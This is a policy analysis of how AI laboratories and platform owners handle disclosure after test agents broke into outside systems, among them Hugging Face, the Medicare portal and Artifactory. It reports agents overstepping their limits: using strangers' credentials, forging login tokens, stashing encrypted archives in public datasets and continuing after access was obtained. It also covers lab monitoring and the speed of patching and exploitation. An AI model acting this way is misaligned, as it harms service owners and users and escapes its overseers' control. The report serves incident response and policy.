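Laboratories are right that attribution takes time. OpenAI found the Medicare case while reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age. The size of the search explains why OpenAI didn't find the break-in sooner, but not the 29 days that followed the discovery. OpenAI's explanation for those days was that it was "validating and investigating the facts".

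The owner could have established some of those facts more easily. Services Australia confirmed the flaw within about four days of opening the email, including a weekend. In the Hugging Face case, the link to OpenAI's models became clear only when the two companies compared their findings. Early contact can therefore shorten the investigation. In its first message, a laboratory could say that an agent appears to have entered the system, list what it has seen so far, and promise to correct any errors.

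Critics may also worry that an early warning reveals a flaw before it is fixed. The risk is small for a live service such as the Medicare portal, because the agency that receives the warning can take the service offline. The risk is greater when the agent got in through a product that thousands of other companies use. The affected owner may have to bring in outside investigators and tell its own customers, and anyone who learns the details could leak them.

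The laboratory can reduce that risk by sending different information to each party. The owner needs the times, the accounts and files the agent touched, and a way to stop it from coming back, while the vendor needs the working exploit. Sometimes the owner also needs some of the technical details to check its system properly, and it should then get them under the same embargo as the vendor.

The timing of a public announcement is harder to decide. After the email, Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready. A tester that gives the owner same-day notice can still make the public announcement later, and the owner can fairly ask for a few days to look for damage. But the owner shouldn't be able to ask for indefinite silence if other people's data is involved.

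False alarms could become the biggest problem if laboratories commit to same-day notice. OpenAI has already informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. One of Anthropic's models scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one, and 9,000 warnings about scans would make the warning about the break-in easy to miss. A sensible threshold for same-day notice would be evidence that an agent got into a system, changed something or obtained working credentials. Laboratories could report failed attempts in a later summary.

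Even then, first impressions will sometimes be wrong. Albanese named three other Australian sites that OpenAI's agents might have used, and Marles described those interactions as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The later timeline shows that the agent had first tried, without success, to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The government could correct its account without much harm. Marles also called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", which may well be right, but the owner can judge that better than the laboratory can.

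### What OpenAI and Anthropic have changed

When OpenAI's monitoring system detects worrying behaviour, the company aims to alert its own security and research staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a change from 27 June, when on-call staff saw agents misusing Artifactory and advised that the test could continue. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

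OpenAI's plans for warning outsiders were much vaguer at first. In its report of 26 August, it promised a protocol that would settle who decides to stop a system and who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", but it set no time limit for those notices. By then it had known about the Medicare break-in for at least two weeks, and it took another 15 days to email Services Australia.

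Kwon went further in October, telling the committee, "Even if we don't fully understand the situation, we are just going to notify." OpenAI also promised regular updates to affected parties and a review of its agents' tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon said real-time monitoring had enabled OpenAI to warn New South Wales within 48 hours, which is still slower than same-day notice but a great improvement on the Medicare case.

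These promises are voluntary, and Kwon said OpenAI would support a legal duty to disclose. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that Australia intends to create such a duty and require immediate reports. However, the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting.

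Anthropic's first changes, announced on 30 July, were mostly about finding incidents sooner. It planned to monitor test transcripts continuously, improve its investigation tools and check outside testing companies more rigorously. Its July review had covered 141,006 test runs. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that by October Anthropic had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government sites and found none. The July plan sets no time limit for telling an affected owner. Anthropic took three days that month, but it hasn't promised to do the same in future.

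## Does keeping a flaw secret still protect its users?

A laboratory that has warned the owner of a hacked system must still decide when everyone else should learn about the flaw. Supporters of short embargoes think attackers will probably find it in the meantime, which supporters of long ones doubt. They also disagree about what happens once the vendor releases a fix, since attackers can study the fix while customers are still installing it.

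In 2017, before language models were much use for finding flaws, two groups of researchers measured how often separate finders discovered the same flaw. Anthropic and Project Zero both say the risk of this is now higher, but neither has published a rate. Artifactory is a well-dated example, from August 2026, of attacks after a fix.

### Rediscovery before AI

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the American research organisation RAND, examined how long a private research group could expect its flaws to stay secret. It studied 207 exploits that one such group had collected between 2002 and 2016. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stock. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted about 18 months or less and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

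A constant rate of discovery fitted these data well. On that assumption, a flaw that has stayed secret for five years is as likely to be found by somebody else next month as one discovered yesterday. If the rate is r per day, the chance that somebody else finds the flaw within t days is 1 − exp(−rt). A 5.7% chance over a year makes r about 0.00016, which gives a chance of about 1.4% during a 90-day embargo and about 0.5% during a 30-day one.

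The study's other figures fall on either side of this estimate. Ablon, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a conference talk about the same data, gives a measured rate of 0.87% over 90 days. The 6.9-year average implies about 3.5% over the same period, but it comes from only 127 of the exploits and leaves out flaws in products that were no longer maintained. Whichever figure is right, other people rarely found and disclosed a flaw during a three-month embargo.

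These numbers exclude attackers who found a flaw and kept it secret, so the true risk was higher. Ablon acknowledged that comparing several private collections would have been better, and that the results apply only to collections like this one.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found more overlap in widely used software such as the Chrome browser and Android. The first version of their paper put the share of flaws rediscovered within a year at 15% to 20%, according to Naked Security, a news site run by the security company Sophos. The revised version puts it at 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. Many people hunt for bugs in Chrome and Android, often for bounties, which probably explains some of the gap between this study and RAND's.

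More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original disclosure. At least 6.5% of the Chrome flaws therefore had a second finder within a month, more than ten times what the RAND rate predicts. The rediscovery rate was far from constant, presumably because people found the easy flaws first and the hard ones stayed hidden. If most second finders arrive in the first 30 days, cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 helps only against the minority who arrive later.

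### What the 2026 figures can and can't show

In April 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let anyone order from an online shop for free. He was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. That is about one report every four days. If that rate were typical, someone else would usually find a flaw before even a one-week embargo ended.

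Anand's example doesn't show that it is normal for many people to find the same flaw. He chose it for a blog post arguing that the 90-day window no longer works, and it supported his argument only because so many people had found the flaw. Researchers who turn out to be the first to report a flaw have no such example to offer. The flaw also let people shop for free on a site that all bug hunters can reach, and many of them would check for that. A fair estimate would start with a batch of flaws picked before anyone knew how many people would find each one, and then count how many were reported a second time.

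Google's bounty programme provides something closer to a count: duplicate reports have risen 15-fold since 2023. But Google doesn't give the total number of reports, which has surely grown too, so the chance that somebody else finds any given flaw has probably risen by less. A 15-fold increase is still a useful guess at a bad case. The table shows this chance, calculated with the same formula throughout.

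| Assumed rate | Within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year, as in the RAND data | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 20% a year, the top of the range first published in July 2017 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| 15 times the RAND rate | 1.7% | 7% | 20% |
| A new finder every 4.2 days, as at the online shop | 81% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Anthropic says it is seeing "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" and no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months. For half of all flaws to be rediscovered within a 90-day embargo, the rediscovery rate would have to be about 48 times RAND's. Some flaws may well have reached that rate, but Anthropic gives no figure.

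*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), which announced Project Zero's shorter deadlines, gives none either. Silvanovich writes that a flaw reported today poses a much higher immediate risk to users than one reported last year. She also says that the benefits of delaying publication are declining, but that some remain in the short term.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that 1,654 of the 7,349 entries (23%) in Anthropic's public ledger of findings are duplicates. The article doesn't say what they duplicate, so the figure doesn't show how often outsiders had found the same flaws. But if Anthropic's own models keep finding the same flaws, an outsider with a similar model might find them too.

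Anthropic could probably calculate a rediscovery rate from its own records by counting how many of its findings somebody else reported to the maintainer within 30 days and within 90 days. This count would miss rediscoveries by attackers, who don't report them.

There is less evidence about attackers. They are exploiting almost none of the Glasswing flaws that have CVEs, according to the same Infosecurity Magazine article, which could mean that attackers aren't finding the flaws or that the flaws aren't worth exploiting. Some attackers are automating the search. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November Google's threat researchers found an exposed server with a tool called exploit_agent, built to research flaws and turn them into attacks. Nobody has said how many unknown flaws the tool found.

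### An embargo that lasted hours

The clearest failure of an embargo in 2026 involved Linux. In late April, a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw it had found with an AI scan that took about an hour. The flaw let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. It affected nearly every Linux distribution (a packaged version of the system, such as Ubuntu) since 2017. The Decoder reports that within days, Iranian attackers were using it to hijack servers.

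About a week later, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed a second flaw, Dirty Frag. He had agreed a five-day embargo with the distributions so they could prepare patches together, but it broke within hours when a third party published the same class of flaw. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. According to Tom's Hardware, patches for Copy Fail weren't widely available either when that flaw became public.

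The third party may have found the flaw independently, as The Decoder reports, but it could also have started from the patches Kim had submitted in public. Copy Fail had gone unreported for about nine years, but once public it probably prompted other people to look for similar flaws. The risk of rediscovery can apparently stay low for a long time and then jump when something draws attention to the same code, so a constant rate can't describe it. A finder who learns that somebody has just published a similar flaw should probably abandon the agreed schedule and ask the vendor for a fix or a workaround within days.

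Several finders were also working on Artifactory at the same time, but they don't seem to have found the same flaws. The security company Oligo reported two Artifactory flaws to JFrog on 25 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That was the day before OpenAI's agents first used the token flaw and 11 days before OpenAI's own report. Oligo's flaws were different from the token flaw and let people with little or no access tamper with the information Artifactory keeps about packages. Oligo published its research on 20 August, 56 days after its report, and Infosecurity Magazine mentions no attacks in between.

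JFrog published 43 Artifactory CVEs in about a month that summer, so separate teams had many flaws to find. Ablon suggested in 2017 that low overlap between discoveries might mean flaws are dense. If so, AI could greatly increase the number of discoveries without making any one secret flaw much more likely to be found by someone else. But that depends on different people's models finding different flaws, and the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger may be a reason to doubt that they do.

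### How fast vendors would have to be

Even a high rate of rediscovery doesn't by itself justify publishing a flaw that has no fix. Publication lets every attacker read about the flaw, while a flaw kept secret may never be found again, or may be found by someone who isn't an attacker.

Suppose vendors with a 90-day deadline take all 90 days, and a 30-day deadline makes some of them finish by day 30 while the rest still need 90. The shorter deadline then leaves fewer flaws exposed only if the share of flaws still unfixed at day 30 is smaller than the chance that someone else finds a given flaw in the following 60 days. At the RAND rate, that chance is about 1%. At 15 times the RAND rate, it is about 13%, so vendors would have to fix at least 87% of flaws within 30 days. In 2026 they closed only about a third of Project Zero's reports that quickly.

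If vendors kept missing the 30-day deadline for two-thirds of flaws, the short deadline would protect users better only if someone new found the typical flaw at least once every 54 days or so. That rate is far lower than the online shop's but more than 100 times the RAND rate.

This calculation is crude. It treats everyone who rediscovers a flaw as an attacker, which makes the short deadline look better than it is. It also ignores what customers can do to protect themselves once they know about a flaw, which has the opposite effect. Project Zero shortened its deadline to make vendors faster, so their speed in 2026 may be a poor guide to their speed in 2028.

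The rediscovery evidence therefore favours releasing fixes sooner, but only weakly supports publishing a flaw before it is fixed. It supports Project Zero's gradual cuts more than Anthropic's immediate move to 30 days for serious flaws. It supports OpenAI's open-ended policy least when a vendor has stopped making progress, because the risk that someone else finds the flaw grows until it is fixed. At 15 times the RAND rate, that risk reaches about 59% after a year.

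Thirty days is also far too long for a flaw like the one at the online shop. The owner needs to fix it in the first few days, which is closer to how security teams treat an incident than to any ordinary deadline.

### From fix to attack

Anand also tested how quickly a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, using several security patches released for React, a widely used framework for building websites. According to The Decoder, he had a working exploit in 30 minutes with a language model's help, while experienced people used to need days.

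Anand's exploit came from one trial by an expert on a target he had picked. React's source code is public, which makes a patch easier to read, and the exploit could only knock an application offline. The exploits in Ablon and Bogart's collection took a median of 22 days to develop, but the people who developed them had no patch to point them to the flaw. We can't tell from the two figures how much of the difference is due to AI.

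On 28 August, JFrog announced CVE-2026-82329, a flaw in Artifactory that could let an attacker without an account become an administrator in the default configuration. It released fixed versions the same day. Attacks began on 31 August, according to *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* (Zorz, 2026). The research group watchTowr reported them early on 1 September, according to SC Media, and *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild* (Kovacs, 2026) covered them that day.

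CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September. It gave federal agencies until 5 September to deal with the flaw, according to Bissett (2026) in *JFrog Patched Every Supported Artifactory Branch in a Day*. To get ahead of the first attacks, customers had to install the fix over the weekend between Friday 28 August and Monday 31 August.

These accounts include no claim that AI found the flaw or built the exploits. A security executive quoted by SC Media mentions an AI model's attack on Artifactory earlier in the year, but says it used a different flaw. Even without AI, attackers had good reason to hurry, because whoever controls a company's Artifactory server can tamper with the software the company builds and ships.

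These accounts also don't mention any attacks before 28 August. As far as anyone has reported, the flaw did no harm while it was secret, and the attacks started after JFrog announced it. JFrog had to announce it so that self-hosted customers would know to upgrade. But the case supports keeping a flaw private until there is a fix, and it shows how little time customers have to upgrade afterwards.

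A CISA listing doesn't always mean that criminals moved quickly. On 27 August the agency listed CVE-2026-66384, the Artifactory cache flaw that OpenAI's agents used in July. That was 15 days after JFrog published the flaw and one day after OpenAI described its agents' use of it. Bissett notes that the US National Vulnerability Database cites OpenAI's report, and that there is no other public explanation of how anyone came to exploit the flaw. CISA may therefore have counted an AI agent's conduct during a test as exploitation. The disclosure policies don't make clear whether such conduct counts.

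OpenInfra Europe, which supports open-source software for running data centres, was among the first victims of CVE-2026-82329. Zorz reports that attackers used it to break into the organisation's self-hosted copy of Artifactory on 31 August. CISA's warning came two days later. OpenInfra noticed the break-in on 15 September, when a legitimate user couldn't get in. It told everyone who had downloaded packages from the server since 28 August to stop using them and treat them as potentially compromised. Some of those people may never have run Artifactory themselves, so they would have been exposed to a patch gap they couldn't close.

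These cases support Project Zero's decision to stop withholding technical details for 30 days after a fix. JFrog described CVE-2026-82329 only in general terms, in a passage Bissett quotes, and attackers still needed only three days to exploit it. Anthropic will still withhold details for 30 days after a patch, but this probably helps less than it once did. The delay may still hold back unskilled attackers who need ready-made instructions, and Silvanovich herself calls instant exploitation an "imperfect" model of how attackers behave.

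The same evidence counts most strongly against fixing a flaw quietly, as JFrog did with CVE-2026-65618. In the months before JFrog published that CVE, anyone who compared the fixed version with the previous one could have found the flaw, while customers had no particular reason to update quickly. If attackers can work out a flaw from its patch within hours, the vendor should publish its advisory with the first fixed version and fix every supported branch at once, as JFrog did on 28 August.

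### Customers who can't install the fix

A flaw is fixed for users only once they have installed the update, as Project Zero's Tim Willis pointed out in iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*. JFrog had already protected its cloud customers when it announced CVE-2026-82329, but self-hosted customers had to install updates themselves. To follow every notice that summer, a company on the newest branch needed version 7.161.15 in late July, 7.161.16 or later in mid-August and 7.161.20 at the end of August. Without the last update, it was still exposed to the most serious flaw.

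A company that installs updates on one fixed day a month, as many do, had about a one-in-ten chance that its day would fall between the release of the fix and the first attacks. JFrog might have improved those odds by releasing the fix on a Monday, when more administrators are at work, though it may have feared that attackers were about to find the flaw. This is a good reason to let vendors choose the exact day of publication within a few days, but not to let them delay it for months.

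Some customers had no fix to install. JFrog supports each self-hosted branch for 18 months, and it fixed CVE-2026-82329 in the six branches it still supported. Support for the next oldest, 7.104, had ended on 30 July, 29 days before the announcement. Bissett notes that JFrog's advisory lists 7.104 and older branches as neither affected nor fixed. A company still running one of them can't tell from the advisory whether it is vulnerable, and will get no patch if it is. It has to move to a supported branch, and Bissett advises keeping the server off the internet until then. Customers on 7.111 got a fix in August, but support for that branch ended on 23 October, so they may be in the same position when the next flaw appears.

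Ablon and Bogart called flaws in abandoned products "immortal", because the vendor will never fix them. These made up 6.3% of the RAND collection. Another 10.1% had disappeared from current versions when programmers rewrote the code, but could still be exploited in older ones. Ablon suggested that people who plan attacks should consider both kinds.

No disclosure deadline will get a patch to customers on unsupported versions. An embargo protects them only until the vendor fixes the supported versions, because attackers can then look for the same flaw in the old ones. A vendor could help by testing the most recently retired branches and saying in its advisory whether they are affected. If it won't, a finder that still has a copy of the old version could run the test and publish the result. OpenAI, for instance, had preserved the storage of its own compromised Artifactory server.

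## Flaws in live services that nobody gave permission to test

OpenAI could install an old version of Artifactory on a spare machine and attack it without disturbing anyone. It can't do that with Hugging Face, because only Hugging Face runs the service, on servers that also hold other people's models and datasets. An outsider who tries an exploit there, even just to confirm that a flaw exists, may open a stranger's private files or interrupt somebody's work, and so needs the owner's permission first.

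Many service owners give advance permission for testing through a safe harbour clause. In its 2023 rules for outside researchers, OpenAI promised to treat research that followed the rules as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking law. It also promised not to take legal action over accidental violations in good faith. In return, researchers had to keep to the systems OpenAI listed, use test accounts they owned and report a flaw within 24 hours of finding it. They weren't allowed to try stolen credentials or take over accounts. OpenAI has since moved its detailed rules to its bug bounty page.

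Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) offers similar protection and asks researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. It excludes systems that belong to Anthropic's suppliers, even those at an Anthropic web address, presumably because Anthropic can't give permission on a supplier's behalf. A safe harbour is a promise from one company, so a prosecutor can still bring charges, and a user whose files the researcher opened can still sue.

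Hugging Face's security policy for one of its software libraries directs finders to an invitation-only bug bounty programme. The company's July incident notice also gives a security email address for anyone with a concern. GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* distinguishes flaws in GitHub from flaws in the projects it hosts. Most open-source projects are outside GitHub's bounty programme, and finders must report flaws in them to the address in the project's own security file.

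These rules assume that a person reads them before starting, but an AI agent under test can get into a service before anyone at the laboratory knows it has left the test environment.

### How anti-hacking law treats an accident

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a person who knowingly used a previously unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would be committing a crime. It is less clear whether anyone has committed a crime when an AI agent breaks in and nobody at the laboratory wanted it to.

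The CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer, which includes almost any computer on the internet, without authorisation and obtains information from it. Another provision applies to anyone who intentionally accesses such a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that this second provision could cover a laboratory that runs a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world.

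A weakness in that argument is that the quoted wording requires the access to be intentional, even if the damage is only reckless. OpenAI wanted its agents to attack practice targets. Legal experts cited in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026) see no evidence that developers designed the models to hack into other networks, and expect any criminal case to be very hard to prove.

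Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI and how the case differs from the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. A court upheld Robert Morris's conviction under the CFAA. One difference is that Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged the harm it would do, while OpenAI tried to contain its agents. The comparison would fit better if a laboratory learned that its agents were reaching outside systems and let them continue. An OpenAI team did see forbidden internet access in May, but that isn't the same as knowing about a break-in.

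When Cohen and colleagues wrote in August, no American court had decided how to judge intent in such a case. Two days later, an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity's AI agents had violated the CFAA by entering customers' accounts. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* notes that those agents were acting for human users, unlike OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) says the ruling means that an agent can't violate hacking law, but the person behind it might.

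British law may have a wider gap. The basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to gain unauthorised access. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) suggests that the law may therefore not cover a company that negligently or recklessly releases a system capable of hacking.

Hacking charges against OpenAI look unlikely for now. In June 2026 the president ordered the US attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, according to Cohen and colleagues. But FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress in September that the bureau would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, though its chief executive has said he doesn't plan to sue.

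Alabama's attorney general is investigating OpenAI under consumer protection law, according to MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026). Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports a private lawsuit over the agents' attacks. In October, Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, still saw no clear-cut answer in existing law.

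This uncertainty may discourage full reports, because the details could be used as evidence against the laboratory. Safe harbour clauses reduce the same fear among independent researchers. A platform owner could offer laboratories something narrower, such as a promise not to use a report against the laboratory that sent it if the report is complete and sent promptly. Forgiving the break-in as well would go too far, because laboratories would then have less reason to contain their agents.

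### The gap in the laboratories' own policies

Anthropic's policy does not cover closed-source software that the company has no permission to test, so it excludes most live services that a model might break into. It therefore did not cover the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered, unless the weakness was in open-source software that the organisation was running.

OpenAI's policy is broader because it also covers outside systems that the company uses, and OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer. But its agents entered with strangers' credentials rather than finding the flaws by using the service as a customer would.

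| Where the model finds the flaw | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source software | Covered | Covered |
| Commercial product that the laboratory runs itself | Covered only with permission to test | Covered |
| Live service, during the laboratory's normal use | Covered only with permission to test | Covered |
| Live service that the model breaks into | Not normally covered | Unclear |

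OpenAI could argue that its policy covers the last case too, because its list of ways to find flaws ends with "Other methods as appropriate". Even then, the policy wouldn't help the platform owner much, since it has no step for telling them what an agent read, copied or changed.

The remaining rules are those set by the service's owner. OpenAI says it generally follows the recipient's reporting procedure, so it would report a flaw at Hugging Face to Hugging Face's security team. Following that procedure doesn't retroactively authorise the break-in, and a form for ordinary bug reports may have no place for a list of stolen passwords. OpenAI's promise to Australia's parliament comes closer to a rule for break-ins, but it mostly concerns how soon to give notice.

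### Stop, delete and report

OpenAI's 2023 policy already had a good rule for outside researchers. If a flaw gave them access to other people's data, they had to "cease testing, delete local information, and submit a report immediately". The rule covered source code and login secrets as well as personal information. Anthropic likewise tells researchers to keep no data and to mention any accidental access in their report.

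By that standard, OpenAI's agents should have stopped before they reached Hugging Face's internal systems, because the same policy ruled out using other people's credentials. They should have stopped on 11 July at the latest, when one of Hugging Face's servers gave them its own credentials, but they carried on for two more days. A laboratory can't rely on an agent to follow the rule, so it has to end the test itself once monitoring shows that the agent has somebody else's data. OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym tests soon after investigating the alert of 19 July, and it reported to Hugging Face the next day.

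The deletion rule suits a researcher who has opened a few records by mistake, but a laboratory that deletes everything immediately after a large break-in destroys the owner's best evidence of what the agents took. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions largely from agent logs that it recovered from an outside machine.

The laboratory should save one sealed copy and quickly remove every copy that outsiders can reach. The owner can then inspect the sealed copy, and the laboratory can delete it once the owner and any investigators have finished. OpenAI did part of this with the files its agents had stored on an outside service, preserving them and removing the public versions.

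Data that an agent copies during training may also affect the model, because training adjusts the model in response to what its agents did, and a model can sometimes memorise material from training. An evaluation normally leaves the model unchanged. In one of OpenAI's incidents, on 13 May, an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a file. Deleting the log of such a run wouldn't remove anything the model had learned from the run.

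On 25 July, OpenAI halted all training and use of the research model behind most of the break-in, and of models derived from it. It also moved the model's saved versions to restricted storage, which makes it harder to extract Hugging Face's data from them. Hugging Face should still know whether any of its data entered a training run and which models that run produced.

### What a full report contains

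A report on a break-in has to help the owner find everything the agents touched, so it needs more than the steps to reproduce a flaw. The table lists the main parts of such a report, with examples from OpenAI's August account.

| Part of the report | What the owner can do with it | Example from Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | Close every way in | A way to read part of a server's memory |
| Affected accounts | Warn the users | 14 users' credentials, which an agent found in a public dataset on 10 July |
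| Credentials obtained | Cancel and replace them | Access to cloud services, code repositories and the staff messaging system |
| Copied data | Tell the people it belongs to | Four private code repositories and a 731 MB file from a user's account |
| Files and changes left behind | Remove or reverse them | A private archive that an agent encrypted, split into five parts and posted in a public dataset |
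| What the laboratory still holds | Inspect it and agree when to delete it | Preserved files, logs and the research model's saved versions |

The list of flaws should include those the agents didn't need. Hugging Face's summary of its investigation, which Schneier reproduces, lists two ways in, and the flaw that exposed a server's memory isn't one of them. An owner who closed only the main route could leave another open.

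A disclosure also needs to explain fully which credentials were exposed. OpenAI's agents obtained secret material that Hugging Face used to create login tokens, and used it to forge one. They could have forged another even after Hugging Face replaced the stolen passwords, so Hugging Face also had to know that this material was no longer safe. The agents had also connected an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network, and changing passwords alone might not have removed it.

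OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence too. Hugging Face said the agents opened only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests they were trying to pass. The company could check this against its own records, which OpenAI didn't have. In its first report, a laboratory should therefore state which items it has confirmed and which it only suspects, so that the owner can correct the list.

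A report this complete would be very useful to an attacker, so the laboratory should send the credentials and the attack code separately, over an encrypted channel, to as few people as possible.

### When the mistake is a customer's

Some weaknesses that the agents used in July were in customers' own spaces on a platform that was working properly. GitHub's bounty rules offer a way to distinguish such weaknesses from flaws in the platform. GitHub runs certain automatic jobs in a sandbox, an isolated space where users may run any code they like. Escaping the sandbox to reach another user's data counts as a flaw, but running code inside it doesn't. The platform is responsible for keeping customers apart, and each customer is responsible for what it leaves open in its own space.

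| Party in July 2026 | Weakness | Who can repair it | Who else should know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face users with exposed credentials | Somebody had published the credentials | The user or Hugging Face | The owner of any public dataset that contains them |
| A user of "Organization 1" | A published credential | The user or Organization 1 | Hugging Face and JFrog, because of what the agents stored there |
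| A customer of Modal Labs | A web service that anyone could use to run code | The customer | Modal, and Hugging Face as a victim |

When a user's credential is exposed, the laboratory should tell the platform first, because the platform can cancel the credential at once and usually knows how to reach the user. Even if the laboratory has only the credential, it shouldn't log in to look for an email address, since that would be another unauthorised visit. The user still needs a personal message explaining what the agents did with the account. The person who published the dataset also has to remove the credentials from it.

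On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised its whole community to replace access tokens and check recent account activity. That was sensible while nobody knew how many accounts the attacker had used, but it doesn't replace a direct warning to the 14 users whose credentials the agent shared with other agents. The owners of six credentials that OpenAI's agents had used on 26 May also wouldn't have known from this advice to look for activity from seven weeks earlier. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July break-in, but those users have just as much reason to check their accounts.

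Organization 1 is OpenAI's name for a software storage company. OpenAI's agents kept credentials and attack code in a customer's account there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents affected the company's systems or other customers.

The company still needs to know, because it may be the only party that can see who downloaded the files, and it can preserve its records before they expire. The account's owner needs a different warning, because an agent also added a label to an existing software package in the account. Anyone who downloads packages from the account should be able to find out whether they received something an agent put there. If the owner doesn't answer, Organization 1 could suspend the package and post a notice on its page.

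Modal Labs rents out computing power. One of its customers ran an application for CyberGym, a test of hacking ability, and left it open, so anyone on the internet could run code there. An agent used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that Modal's own platform "was not compromised in any way", which is consistent with OpenAI's account.

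The customer and Modal should hear first, at the same time. Only the customer can decide who may use the application and add a login. Modal can suspend the application if the customer is asleep or on holiday, and it will want to check for itself that the agent didn't reach anyone else.

The laboratory also has to describe the weakness accurately. On 28 July, OpenAI said that its models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services, and that one of the accounts had served as a relay. That account sounds like the Modal customer's, although that customer's application needed no credential. If so, a customer relying on the description might have changed a password and left the application open.

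Hugging Face recovered some of its evidence from this customer's space while stopping the attack. That raises no problem if the customer or Modal gave permission, but a defender who accesses someone else's system without it could face prosecution under hacking laws. Mishcon de Reya warns that these laws may not distinguish defenders from attackers, and that a defender can't be sure prosecutors will be lenient. Defenders would have less reason to take that risk if laboratories handed over their own logs early.

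### Why these flaws often get no CVE

A CVE mainly helps people who have to install a fix. In its policy on CVEs for its own products, OpenAI (2025) says it will generally assign one for a flaw in software it distributes but not for a flaw on its own servers. It won't assign one for a misconfiguration, such as an open page or a badly chosen setting. Under rules like these, most of the weaknesses in live services that agents exploited in 2026 would get no CVE.

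There are good reasons for such a policy. Users of a live service have no version to check or update, and security teams already have far more CVEs than they can handle.

Without a CVE, the public still loses a record of the flaw, and two reports may describe the same flaw under different names. CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities is organised by CVE, so a break-in at a live service may never appear there. Counts of the flaws that AI models find will also mostly cover products that customers install. JFrog looks worse than Hugging Face on such a count, partly because it has to tell its self-hosted customers what to update.

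A flaw in a live service can also come from software that others use. One route into Hugging Face involved fsspec, an open-source library that programs use to read files from many kinds of storage. If the fault was in how Hugging Face had set up the library, fixing that setup was enough. If it was in the library itself, other companies might have the same flaw, and they would need a CVE and a fixed version. The finder and the platform owner should determine which it was before they treat the repair as finished.

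Platform owners could keep a public record without using CVEs. Hugging Face's notice already explained in general terms how the attacker got in, what it had reached and what Hugging Face had repaired. If such notices also included a reference number and the dates when the owner learned of each flaw and repaired it, outsiders could compare live services with products like Artifactory. Owners may resist publishing those dates because repairing a flaw quietly attracts no criticism.

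### Whether to name the service

OpenAI named Hugging Face and later Artifactory but has kept Organization 1 anonymous. Axios still called Organization 1 an unnamed service in its August coverage of OpenAI's report.

Naming the affected service lets customers check their accounts and decide whether they still trust it. Other laboratories can also search their records for visits to the same service, which could matter if several models look for the same test answers. If the service isn't named, suspicion can fall on every similar company, and journalists may find the name anyway. Reuters reported Modal's involvement before OpenAI had named any of the four services.

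Modal's experience is also the best argument against naming the affected service. Axios called Modal the second company that OpenAI's agents had hacked, though the same article quoted Bubna's denial. Forlini reports that Hugging Face had to update its account to clarify that Modal's infrastructure was sound. A company that expects such headlines has less reason to help an investigation, especially if a customer made the mistake. Naming a service before the customer has closed the opening can also lead new attackers to it.

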